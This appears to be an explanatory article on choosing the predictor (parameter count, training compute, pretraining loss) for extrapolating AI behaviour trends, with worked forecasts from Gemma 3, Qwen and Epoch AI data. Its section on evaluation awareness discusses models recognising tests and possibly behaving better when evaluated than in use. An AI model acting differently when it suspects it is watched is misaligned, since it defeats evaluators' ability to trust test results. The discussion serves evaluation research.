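# Choosing the independent variable when extrapolating trends in AI behaviour

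## What a behavioural trend is, and what a predictor has to do

A behavioural trend is a fitted relation between how often AI models do something and some measure of the models, such as their size or the amount of computation used to train them. Analysts use these trends to forecast the behaviour of models that do not exist yet. Usually, someone at a developer, a regulator or an evaluation group has to predict how often an upcoming language model, stronger than any existing one, will do a given thing, such as solve a certain kind of coding problem or agree with a user who is wrong. The analyst runs the existing models on a fixed set of prompts, records a rate for each, plots the rates against the chosen measure, fits a curve, and reads off the predicted rate at the point where the new model should fall.

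The predictor is the measure on the horizontal axis, and choosing it matters more than it may seem. The same dozen models may follow a clear trend when plotted against one predictor and scatter when plotted against another. Worse, two predictors may fit the data about equally well but give different forecasts, because the new model is slightly beyond the data on one and far beyond it on the other.

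The behaviour can be an ability, which is what a model can do when it tries, or a disposition, which is what it tends to do, such as flattering the user. Tests measure both as rates between 0 and 1. For an ability this is a success rate. For a disposition it can be the proportion of scenarios in which a model chooses the harmful action, which is how Scale AI scores the test suite *PropensityBench*.

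Abilities and dispositions differ in one way that matters for curve fitting, though. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) assumes that more of an ability never hurts, but that a model can have too much or too little of a disposition. In its example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50% and $500 with probability 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a timid model would take the first and a reckless model the last. This distinction is about how a disposition affects success on a task, not how the disposition changes as models grow. Still, it means we can't infer that a disposition must increase with scale just because abilities do.

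### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta post-trained the chat versions of its Llama 2 models, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

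Llama 2 is also an example of a model family, meaning models of several sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe and data. Meta trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each on 2 trillion tokens. N denotes the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens:

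C ≈ 6ND

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gives 6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 FLOP. The estimate leaves out post-training. It also leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with context length, but that part is small for large models and short contexts.

Within Llama 2, D is the same for every size, so compute is the parameter count times a constant. A fit against the logarithm of N and a fit against the logarithm of C are then the same line, shifted sideways, and nobody can tell from Llama 2 alone which of the two quantities the behaviour depends on. They can be distinguished only when the plot includes families trained on different numbers of tokens.

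Pretraining loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts. For each token of ordinary text one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm, flips the sign, and averages. A loss of 2.065 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13%, on a geometric average. The usual formula for how the loss depends on size and data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

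L(N,D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

The constant e is the loss that remains because text itself is unpredictable, and no model can get below it. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The term b/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks towards zero as D grows.

Under this formula, two models with equal compute can have different losses because they can have different numbers of parameters and training tokens. Fixing C fixes the product of N and D, so more parameters means fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives L = e + a/N^α + b(6N/C)^β, where increasing N reduces the second term and increases the third. Loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate N.

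For numbers one needs the constants. The ones that Hoffmann's team published came from an optimisation that had stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found when they refitted the formula to 240 runs reconstructed from a plot. Their corrected values are e = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Here is what those values imply for three ways of spending the compute of the smallest Llama 2, 8.4×10^22 FLOP:

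| Parameters N | Tokens D | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.182 | 0.066 | 2.065 |
| 27 billion | 520 billion | 0.114 | 0.108 | 2.039 |
| 700 billion | 20 billion | 0.037 | 0.356 | 2.210 |

The middle row is about the best possible. The bottom row looks only slightly worse, but the same constants imply that a well-balanced run could match its loss of 2.210 with roughly 3.4×10^21 FLOP, so the oversized model wastes about 96% of its budget. The true waste is probably larger, because the 700-billion-parameter model is far outside the range of the runs used to fit the constants, which stop at around 16 billion parameters. It would also have only 0.03 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 out of their main fit because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts.

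Nobody would train that model, but milder versions of the mistake were once normal. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who also cares about the cost of running the model has reason to make it smaller and train it longer. The smallest Llama 2, for example, has about 286 tokens per parameter. So model families still differ in this ratio, often deliberately.

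### Fitting a rate

A straight line fitted to rates can predict impossible values, below 0 or above 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that models at 10^22 FLOP show some behaviour in 2% of trials and models at 10^23 FLOP show it in 10%. With FLOP on a log scale, a straight line through those points gives 18% at 10^24 but −6% at 10^21.

The standard repair is to fit the line to the logit of the rate, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)). A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, a rate of 2% has −3.89 and a rate of 98% has +3.89, and the scale runs on without limit in both directions. The general form of the fit is

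logit(p) = α + βx

where x is the predictor, usually on a logarithmic scale if it is a parameter count or training compute. Here β is the change in the log-odds for each unit of x and α sets the height of the line. (They have nothing to do with the exponents in the loss formula; convention uses the same letters for both.) Translated back into rates, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that crosses 50% at x = −α/β.

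In the invented example β is 1.69 per factor of ten in compute, and the fit gives 38% at 10^24 FLOP and 77% at 10^25. The straight line gave 18% and 26%. Two data points are not enough to tell which is right, and much of any long-range forecast comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

In practice the analyst fits the raw counts, because a model that never shows the behaviour in 200 trials has a logit of minus infinity. Logistic regression does this by finding the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Not every rate can run from 0 to 1. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, and faulty answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) allows for this with an extra scale factor between 0.8 and 1, and the best value was 1 in most of its experiments.

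Ruan and colleagues also write the ordinary compute version of the fit with a subscript f on both α and β, because each family has its own values. This dependence on family is the method's main problem. An analyst who has three sizes of one family can estimate α and β for that family, but learns nothing about their values for a family that isn't in the data. Sometimes the slopes agree and only the heights differ. The difference is then a family offset, a constant amount by which all models of one family lie above or below the common trend. With an ideal predictor, the same α and β would fit every family.

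### Four requirements

A predictor x would have to satisfy the following:

1. Analysts can measure x in the same way in every family.
2. Two models with the same x behave alike, whatever their family.
3. Someone knows the value of x for the future model, or can forecast it.
4. The range of the fit, meaning the span of x among the models in it, reaches near the target.

Even parameter counts are not always measured the same way. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers), while Hoffmann's team counts everything. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) analyses this mismatch. The choice of method may not matter much, though. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting on models of 4 to 268 million parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

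Loss is a harder case because developers split text into tokens differently, so average loss per token isn't comparable between them. Dividing the total loss on a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes gives a common unit, bits per byte, but the forecaster still has to choose which text to use. Compute is hard to calculate for proprietary models such as GPT-4 because their developers often do not publish N or D.

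Candidate predictors most visibly fail the requirement that equal x should mean equal behaviour. Touvron and colleagues list MMLU scores for four pretrained models with 7 billion parameters: 26.2 for Falcon, 26.8 for MPT, 35.1 for the first Llama and 45.3 for Llama 2. Falcon and MPT score barely above guessing, although they have the same parameter count as Llama 2, which answers nearly half the questions correctly.

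Compute predicts some behaviours better than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to fit S-shaped curves relating attainable accuracy to pretraining compute. Curves from earlier model generations remained accurate for later ones on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, however, the accuracy attainable at fixed compute kept rising, so a forecast from the older models would have been too low.

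For loss, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data is the same, but the data usually differs between model families. No pretraining measure can distinguish a pretrained model from its chat version, which matters most for dispositions. The two have the same N, D, C and pretraining loss, but the chat version has gone through months of work meant to change its behaviour.

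Compute has an advantage as x because its value can be known in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer often knows the compute budget before training, from the number of chips and the time available, though an outsider has to estimate it. Given the budget and a planned model size, the loss formula forecasts the loss. A capability score, which condenses results on many benchmarks into one number or a few, does not exist until someone has trained and tested the model. The forecaster therefore has to forecast the score first, and any error in it carries over into the predictions based on it. This conflicts with the requirement that models with equal x behave equally, because the closer a predictor is to behaviour, the later its value can be known.

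*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how close to the target's compute the fitted models need to be. It predicts the pass rates of Pythia-12B, an openly available model pretrained with 2.16×10^22 FLOP, using only models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. When all the fitted models were further below it, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This is one target and one benchmark, so the factor of 100 is a rough guide at best.

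None of the usual predictors meets all four requirements. Parameter count and compute can be available early but leave large gaps between model families. Loss closes those gaps only where the pretraining data match. A capability score is the best candidate for putting families on one scale, but the score itself has to be forecast. The choice of predictor also affects how far the trend must be extrapolated, since a future model may have ten times the compute of any model in the fit but a loss only a few hundredths lower.

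## Fitting a behaviour against parameter count or training compute

The simplest behavioural trend uses models of different sizes from one family. The analyst fits a straight line to the logit of each model's rate of the behaviour, against the logarithm of parameter count N or training compute C, and extends the line to the planned model's value of N or C.

With ln N on the horizontal axis, the line logit(p) = α + β ln N is another way of writing

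p/(1−p) = e^α × N^β

so the method assumes that the odds of the behaviour grow as a power of the parameter count. Some analysts fit the error rate instead, with ln(error) = ln a − γ ln N. For strong models this makes little difference, because when errors are rare the odds of success are about 1/error, and β comes out close to γ. For weak models the error version breaks down, since below some size it gives an error rate above 100%.

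This method has two advantages. The developer knows N and C in advance, and models in the same family usually share their data, tokenizer and post-training recipe, so they differ mainly in size. However, the models in some of the families below share less than their names suggest.

### A worked forecast

Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, is a convenient test because Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives training tokens and scores for four sizes. Google trained the 1B model (1 billion parameters) on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. With C ≈ 6ND (6 × parameters × training tokens), their training compute was about 1.2×10^22, 9.6×10^22, 8.6×10^23 and 2.3×10^24 FLOP.

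The table gives forecasts for the largest model from a least-squares line fitted to the logits of the three smaller models' scores. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). All scores are for the post-trained models.

| Benchmark | Scores at 1B, 4B, 12B | 27B forecast from N | 27B forecast from C | 27B actual |
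|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.0, 75.6, 83.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.7, 43.6, 60.6 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 19.2, 30.8, 40.9 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |

Both lines predict the 27B model's MATH result well but overestimate the other two by 5 to 10 points, although the model is only 2.25 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. The compute line is more accurate in each case. Google tripled both the parameters and the training tokens between the 4B and 12B models but added hardly any tokens between 12B and 27B, and only the compute line accounts for that change.

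Neither line captures the flattening of the trend as models grow. On MMLU-Pro, the logit rose by 2.5 per factor of ten in parameters between 1B and 4B, 1.4 between 4B and 12B, and 0.9 between 12B and 27B. An analyst with three models could have seen the first drop in slope but would have struggled to tell it from noise, because a line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for judging the fit. The models also all come from one family, so the evidence for compute's advantage over parameter count is only suggestive.

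### How the exponent changes with the axis

Researchers often summarise a trend by its exponent, and the exponent depends on which of the two predictors they used. Suppose that some burden, say the hours of expert testing needed to find a certain flaw, grows as N^γ. Suppose also that the developer gives larger models more data, with D growing as N^k. Then

C = 6ND ∝ N^(1+k), so N ∝ C^(1/(1+k)), and the burden grows as C^(γ/(1+k)).

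If every size gets the same number of tokens, then k = 0 and the exponent is the same on both axes. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies, then k = 1, compute grows as N², and the exponent on compute is half the exponent on parameters. Here is what this does to a burden that grows as N^0.5:

| Family | Compute | Exponent on C | Growth in burden over 100 times the compute |
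|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens at every size | C ∝ N | 0.5 | 10 times |
| Gemma 3 from 1B to 12B | C ∝ N^1.72 | 0.29 | 3.8 times |
| Tokens proportional to parameters | C ∝ N² | 0.25 | 3.2 times |

If an analyst measures an exponent of 0.5 against parameter count in a proportional family and then applies it to a hundredfold increase in compute, the forecast burden will be three times too high. The slope β of a logit fit converts in the same way. For MATH in the Gemma 3 example, the odds of a correct answer grow as N^0.70 or as C^0.40, and the ratio of these exponents is close to the 1.72 in the table.

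Real model families don't always keep to one value of k. Llama 2 did, with the same number of training tokens at every size. In Alibaba's Qwen2 family, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the ordinary models from 1.5B upwards trained on the same dataset of 7 trillion tokens, but the 0.5B model trained on 12 trillion. The 1.5B model therefore has 3 times the parameters of the 0.5B model but used only 1.75 times the compute. In Gemma 3, k is 0.72 up to 12B and then falls to 0.19, so a perfect power law in N would appear as a bent line against C, and vice versa. An analyst should therefore convert between the axes using the actual token count for each size, rather than a rule about how developers usually scale.

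### Evaluation awareness and the missing power law

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Evaluators care about it because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that this ability follows a power law in parameter count, and proposed using the law to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes per family and found no such law.

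Chaudhary's team used probes, which read information out of a model's internal activations, instead of asking the models questions. At each layer of a model, they recorded activations for a synthetic set of 203 contrasting entries, some implying a test and some implying ordinary use. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction in activation space. They then projected the activations for each of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset onto that direction and checked how well the resulting scores separated test prompts from deployment prompts.

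They measured separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The team plotted the distance from 0.5 at each model's best layer against parameter count. They used the distance so that a probe that consistently ranks the two kinds in reverse would still count.

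The paper reports 15 models in four families, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, but names only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS model. The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which the team also tested but left out of the main analysis.

The evidence for the power-law claim is weak. It consists of a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line, and the paper reports no exponent, measure of fit or comparison with another curve. A rising power law also can't hold indefinitely, since the distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. Three of the four model families have only one or two sizes, and above 27B the trend depends on a single model, Llama 3.1 70B.

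Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen for "anomalous awareness patterns", citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training. The Qwen scores in their appendix do not rise with model size. Excluding a family partly because its results look odd tends to make the remaining trend look cleaner than it is. They kept Gemma 3 27B, even though its signal peaked at layer 3, much as Qwen 2.5 32B's peaked at layer 2.

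Picking each model's best layer adds another, smaller bias. Larger models generally have more layers and so more chances at a high score, and the team chose the best layer with the same prompts they used to report the result. The effect may be slight, because neighbouring layers tend to hold similar information. The chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, mattered more. When the team tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave much higher peaks than the other two.

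Manek used the same 203 contrasting entries and 400 test prompts on 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment, and counted the correct answers. Half the prompts come from each source, so guessing gives 50%. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

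| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
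| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5 the probe score rises, drops sharply at 7B and then partly recovers. A straight line fitted to the six scores against log N is almost flat and explains less than 2% of their variance. In Gemma 2 the score falls steadily as the models grow.

The Qwen results also show the risk of sampling only one or two sizes per family. Of the 15 pairs that six sizes make, the larger model scores higher in 7 and lower in 8. An analyst who had tested only two sizes of Qwen 2.5 could therefore have reported either trend, depending on which two.

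Some of the variation is noise. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.024 by a standard approximation. The difference between 14B and 32B is well within that, but the drops of about 0.10 from 3B to 7B and 0.17 across Gemma 2 are probably too large to be noise.

Manek also tested the contamination explanation on the prompts, first by giving each model the first 60% of a question to complete. The overlap with the real ending was low for every model, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no meaningful difference between Qwen and the other families. The test prompts were also harder for every model to predict than comparable prompts from the same dataset, whereas memorised text should be easier. Neither check rules out that the models were trained on a lot of text about AI evaluation in general, but both weaken the reason for leaving Qwen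 out.

The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Chaudhary's team used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, so the decline in Gemma 2 does not contradict a rise in Gemma 3. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both tested, and its scores do not rise with size in either study. There, they disagree about whether Qwen should count. The two studies may also compute their scores differently. Manek's table gives the highest AUROC, not the largest distance from 0.5, so a layer that separates the prompts backwards might count in one study but not the other.

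Gemma 2 also breaks the assumption that models in a family share one training method. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for the next token instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. Google trained the 27B model from scratch. The drop in Manek's probe score from 9B to 27B might therefore come from the change of method and have little to do with size. The change of method can't explain the drop from 2B to 9B, since Google distilled both models.

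Architecture varies within families too. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model only 28. It is unknown whether this is related to the dip at 7B, but it means the 7B model is not just a scaled-up version of the 3B model.

Probe scores are also only a proxy for behaviour. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B have the best probe scores in their family, yet they do no better than guessing when asked. Across the six Qwen models, stated accuracy rises by about 5 points per factor of ten in parameters while the probe score stays flat, so an analyst could get either trend by choosing the measure.

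Llama 3.2 1B has the highest probe score and near-chance accuracy, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Manek used only one wording for the question, and another might give different accuracies. Neither probe score nor accuracy measures whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test, which is what evaluators worry about most.

Manek's study also covers only one dense family, one family of three sizes and one of two, and it stops at 32B, well below the size of the models that evaluators most want forecasts for. Its results are enough to reject a universal power law for these families, but not to rule out a trend in evaluation awareness in larger models or in families trained differently.

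Switching the predictor from parameter count (N) to training compute (C) would not fix the forecast. If a developer trains larger models on at least as many tokens as smaller ones, compute rises with parameter count, so the switch changes the spacing of the points along the axis but not their order. A behaviour that rises, falls and rises again with N will do the same with C, and no straight line fits either plot.

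### Why compute misleads across families

Combining model families gives an analyst far more models to fit, and compute is the natural axis because it accounts for both N and D. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) takes this approach for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 FLOP do no better than guessing, and above that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in that benchmark, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

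The scatter is large enough to make most forecasts for a single model unreliable. In the table behind the plot, Epoch AI lists Llama 3-70B at 7.9×10^24 FLOP and Qwen2.5-72B at 7.8×10^24, but they score 22% and 58% on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per factor of ten, that 36-point gap would correspond to a 130-fold difference in compute. Llama 3.1-70B, which the table lists with the same compute as Llama 3-70B, scores 39%.

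One cause of these gaps is that developers learn to get more out of each operation through better data and algorithms. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better on both benchmarks than older models with the same compute.

The step from Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Compute went up 2.6 times, which on the fitted trend is worth 7 points on MATH Level 5, but the score went up by 15. Qwen Team had filtered the data with Qwen2 models, added more mathematics and code, generated synthetic text with Qwen2-72B-Instruct and changed the post-training. The formula 6ND counts the extra tokens but misses all of that. (Some forecasters convert such gains into extra "effective compute", but they have to estimate the gains first.)

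Compute estimates for distilled models can also omit the compute used to train the larger model. Google DeepMind trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once by distillation from a 7B model. Its average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled. The 6ND formula gives both runs the same compute because it leaves out the training of the 7B model. Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash, noting that Google distilled it from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its compute implicitly includes that of the larger model.

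Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use a router to pick only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists both total and active parameters for two open models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and the smaller has 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times bigger by total parameters but 1.4 times bigger by active parameters. Its training run took 2.1 million GPU-hours, almost 10 times as many as the smaller model's.

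These differences change the fitted slope. On MMLU, at their highest reasoning setting, the two models score 90.0% and 85.3%. For each tenfold increase in size, the logit of the score rises by 0.6 if size is measured in total parameters, 2.9 in active parameters, and between 0.4 and 0.5 in GPU-hours. A forecast for a model ten times larger therefore depends on which measure the analyst uses.

The same problem affects the evaluation-awareness plot, where Chaudhary's team placed GPT-OSS-20B at 20 billion parameters. It has only 3.6 billion active parameters, which would put it next to Phi-3-mini. The team lists the difficulty of placing mixture-of-experts models on a common scale as a limitation. Epoch AI uses active parameters to estimate training compute, since only those are used to process a given token. By this method, DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly an eighth of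 Llama 3-70B's compute, but it scores 42% on GPQA Diamond against Llama's 38%, a difference within the margin of error.

Reinforcement learning has done the most to break the link between pretraining compute and behaviour in recent models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers once used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. That changed from around September 2024, when the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

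In Epoch's example, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get about the same performance. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

Epoch thinks this explains GPT-5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, estimates that staying on that trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

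OpenAI had instead focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch believes OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for experiments to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding.

A compute trend fitted up to GPT-4.5 would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 on every behaviour that increases with compute. But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The trend would have predicted the wrong direction of change for these tasks, and wider error bars would not have fixed that.

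According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute, even though the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest runs, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best competing models.

Adding post-training compute to C is worthwhile but only partly solves the problem. In Epoch's illustration, post-training makes up 1% of the original budget and 9% of the new one, so adding it to the total barely moves the model along the axis, even though it made up for a tenfold cut in pretraining. An operation used for reinforcement learning has a different effect from one used for pretraining, at least at the current margin, but a single sum counts them equally.

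Epoch also points out that total training compute is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its synthetic data. C also excludes experiments before the final run. Epoch believes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if those experiments are included.

A model's behaviour also depends on how much it reasons before answering. The gpt-oss models have three settings for this: low, medium and high. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model scores 56.3% on low, 80.4% on medium and 95.8% on high, without tools. The rise from low to high is 2.9 logits, with no change in training compute. At the same setting, the larger model scores between 0.03 and 0.7 logits higher than the smaller one, with close to ten times the training compute. The smaller model on high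 scores 92.1%, well above the larger one on medium.

The effect of reasoning effort differs by task, and more effort can lower the score. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the smaller model scores 9.0 at low effort, 12.9 at medium and 10.8 at high. Analysts who fit a trend to reasoning models therefore need to keep the setting fixed, or at least record it. They also have to decide which setting the future model will run at, because its training doesn't determine that.

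Fitting against training compute requires compute figures, which analysts can calculate for open models with some error. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI gets 6.3×10^24 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8×10^24 from GPU-hours, and uses the geometric mean. Estimates for closed models are much less reliable. The GPT-4 estimate is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25. The Mistral Large estimate is based on a newspaper's report of what the company spent and an assumed price for GPU time. The GLM-4 estimate is based on a guessed parameter count, and Epoch allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

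A few public estimates of training compute are inferred partly from benchmark scores, so fitting benchmark scores against them would be circular. One example is the estimate of 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Anyone building a compute fit from a public database should check how each estimate was made and drop those that used benchmark scores.

Training compute estimates are missing for most of the newest models. Denain's trend already left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of an estimate. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The leading models released since Grok 4, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, appear to have no published estimate. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5,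 but outsiders currently have no good way to check this. The developers could still plot these models against compute, but anyone else would have to guess the compute before fitting a trend.

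## Fitting a behaviour against pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it reflects anything that improves prediction, including more parameters, more tokens, cleaner data or a better optimiser. Parameter count and training compute measure only the inputs to training, and developers differ in how good a model they get from the same inputs. An analyst who can run the model can measure its loss without knowing its parameter count, number of training tokens or training compute.

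### Measuring every model in bits per byte

Developers compute their reported losses on their own data, so the analyst has to measure every model again on one text:

1. Choose a held-out text, meaning one that none of the models saw in training. Text written after the newest model's training data ends is the safest choice, since a model that has memorised a passage will predict it too well.
2. Cut the text into the same passages for every model. The cuts should fall at the same bytes, not after the same number of tokens, because predictions improve as a model sees more of the preceding text.
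3. Add up the pretrained model's loss on every token of the text.
4. Divide the total by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then by the length of the text in bytes.
5. Fit the logit of the behaviour's rate against the loss in bits per byte. For an ability, the slope will usually be negative, because a lower loss goes with more success.

An invented example shows why step 4 matters. Suppose model A's tokenizer splits a million-byte text into 250,000 tokens, and A's average loss is 2.00 nats per token. Model B's tokenizer splits the same text into 220,000 tokens, and B's average loss is 2.20. A has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 500,000 nats against B's 484,000. That is 0.72 bits per byte for A and 0.70 for B, so B predicts the text slightly better. B's loss per token is higher because each of its tokens covers more text on average.

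Some studies use bits per character instead. In plain English text a character takes up one byte, so the two are nearly the same.

### Why loss should absorb size and token count

In the loss formula, parameters and tokens reduce two separate penalties, so a model can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens has a loss of 2.065. A 27-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss after about 290 billion tokens. The two models differ by a factor of nearly 4 in parameters, 7 in tokens and 1.8 in compute. If they still behave alike, loss predicts the behaviour of this pair better than N or C does.

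There is some reason to expect that they will, since a language model answers a question by predicting text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the link as

p(answer | prompt) = exp(−loss on the answer, given the prompt)

so a model with a low enough loss on correct answers will give correct answers. But pretraining loss is an average over all the text, and exam answers are a tiny part of that. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the held-out text is 90% prose and 10% code. One model has a loss of 0.70 on the prose and 0.50 on the code, and another has 0.68 on both. Both average 0.68 bits per byte, but the first is probably the better programmer. Du and colleagues add that on prompts unlike anything in the training data, performance might depend on other things, such as model size. Whether equal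 loss means equal behaviour is therefore something to test.

### Equal loss, equal scores: the experiments by Du and colleagues

Earlier work had linked loss to performance, but Du's team considered its evidence too narrow because it covered one model series and part of one benchmark collection. They pretrained more than 30 models from scratch, keeping the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. The data was English and Chinese text in a ratio of 4 to 1.

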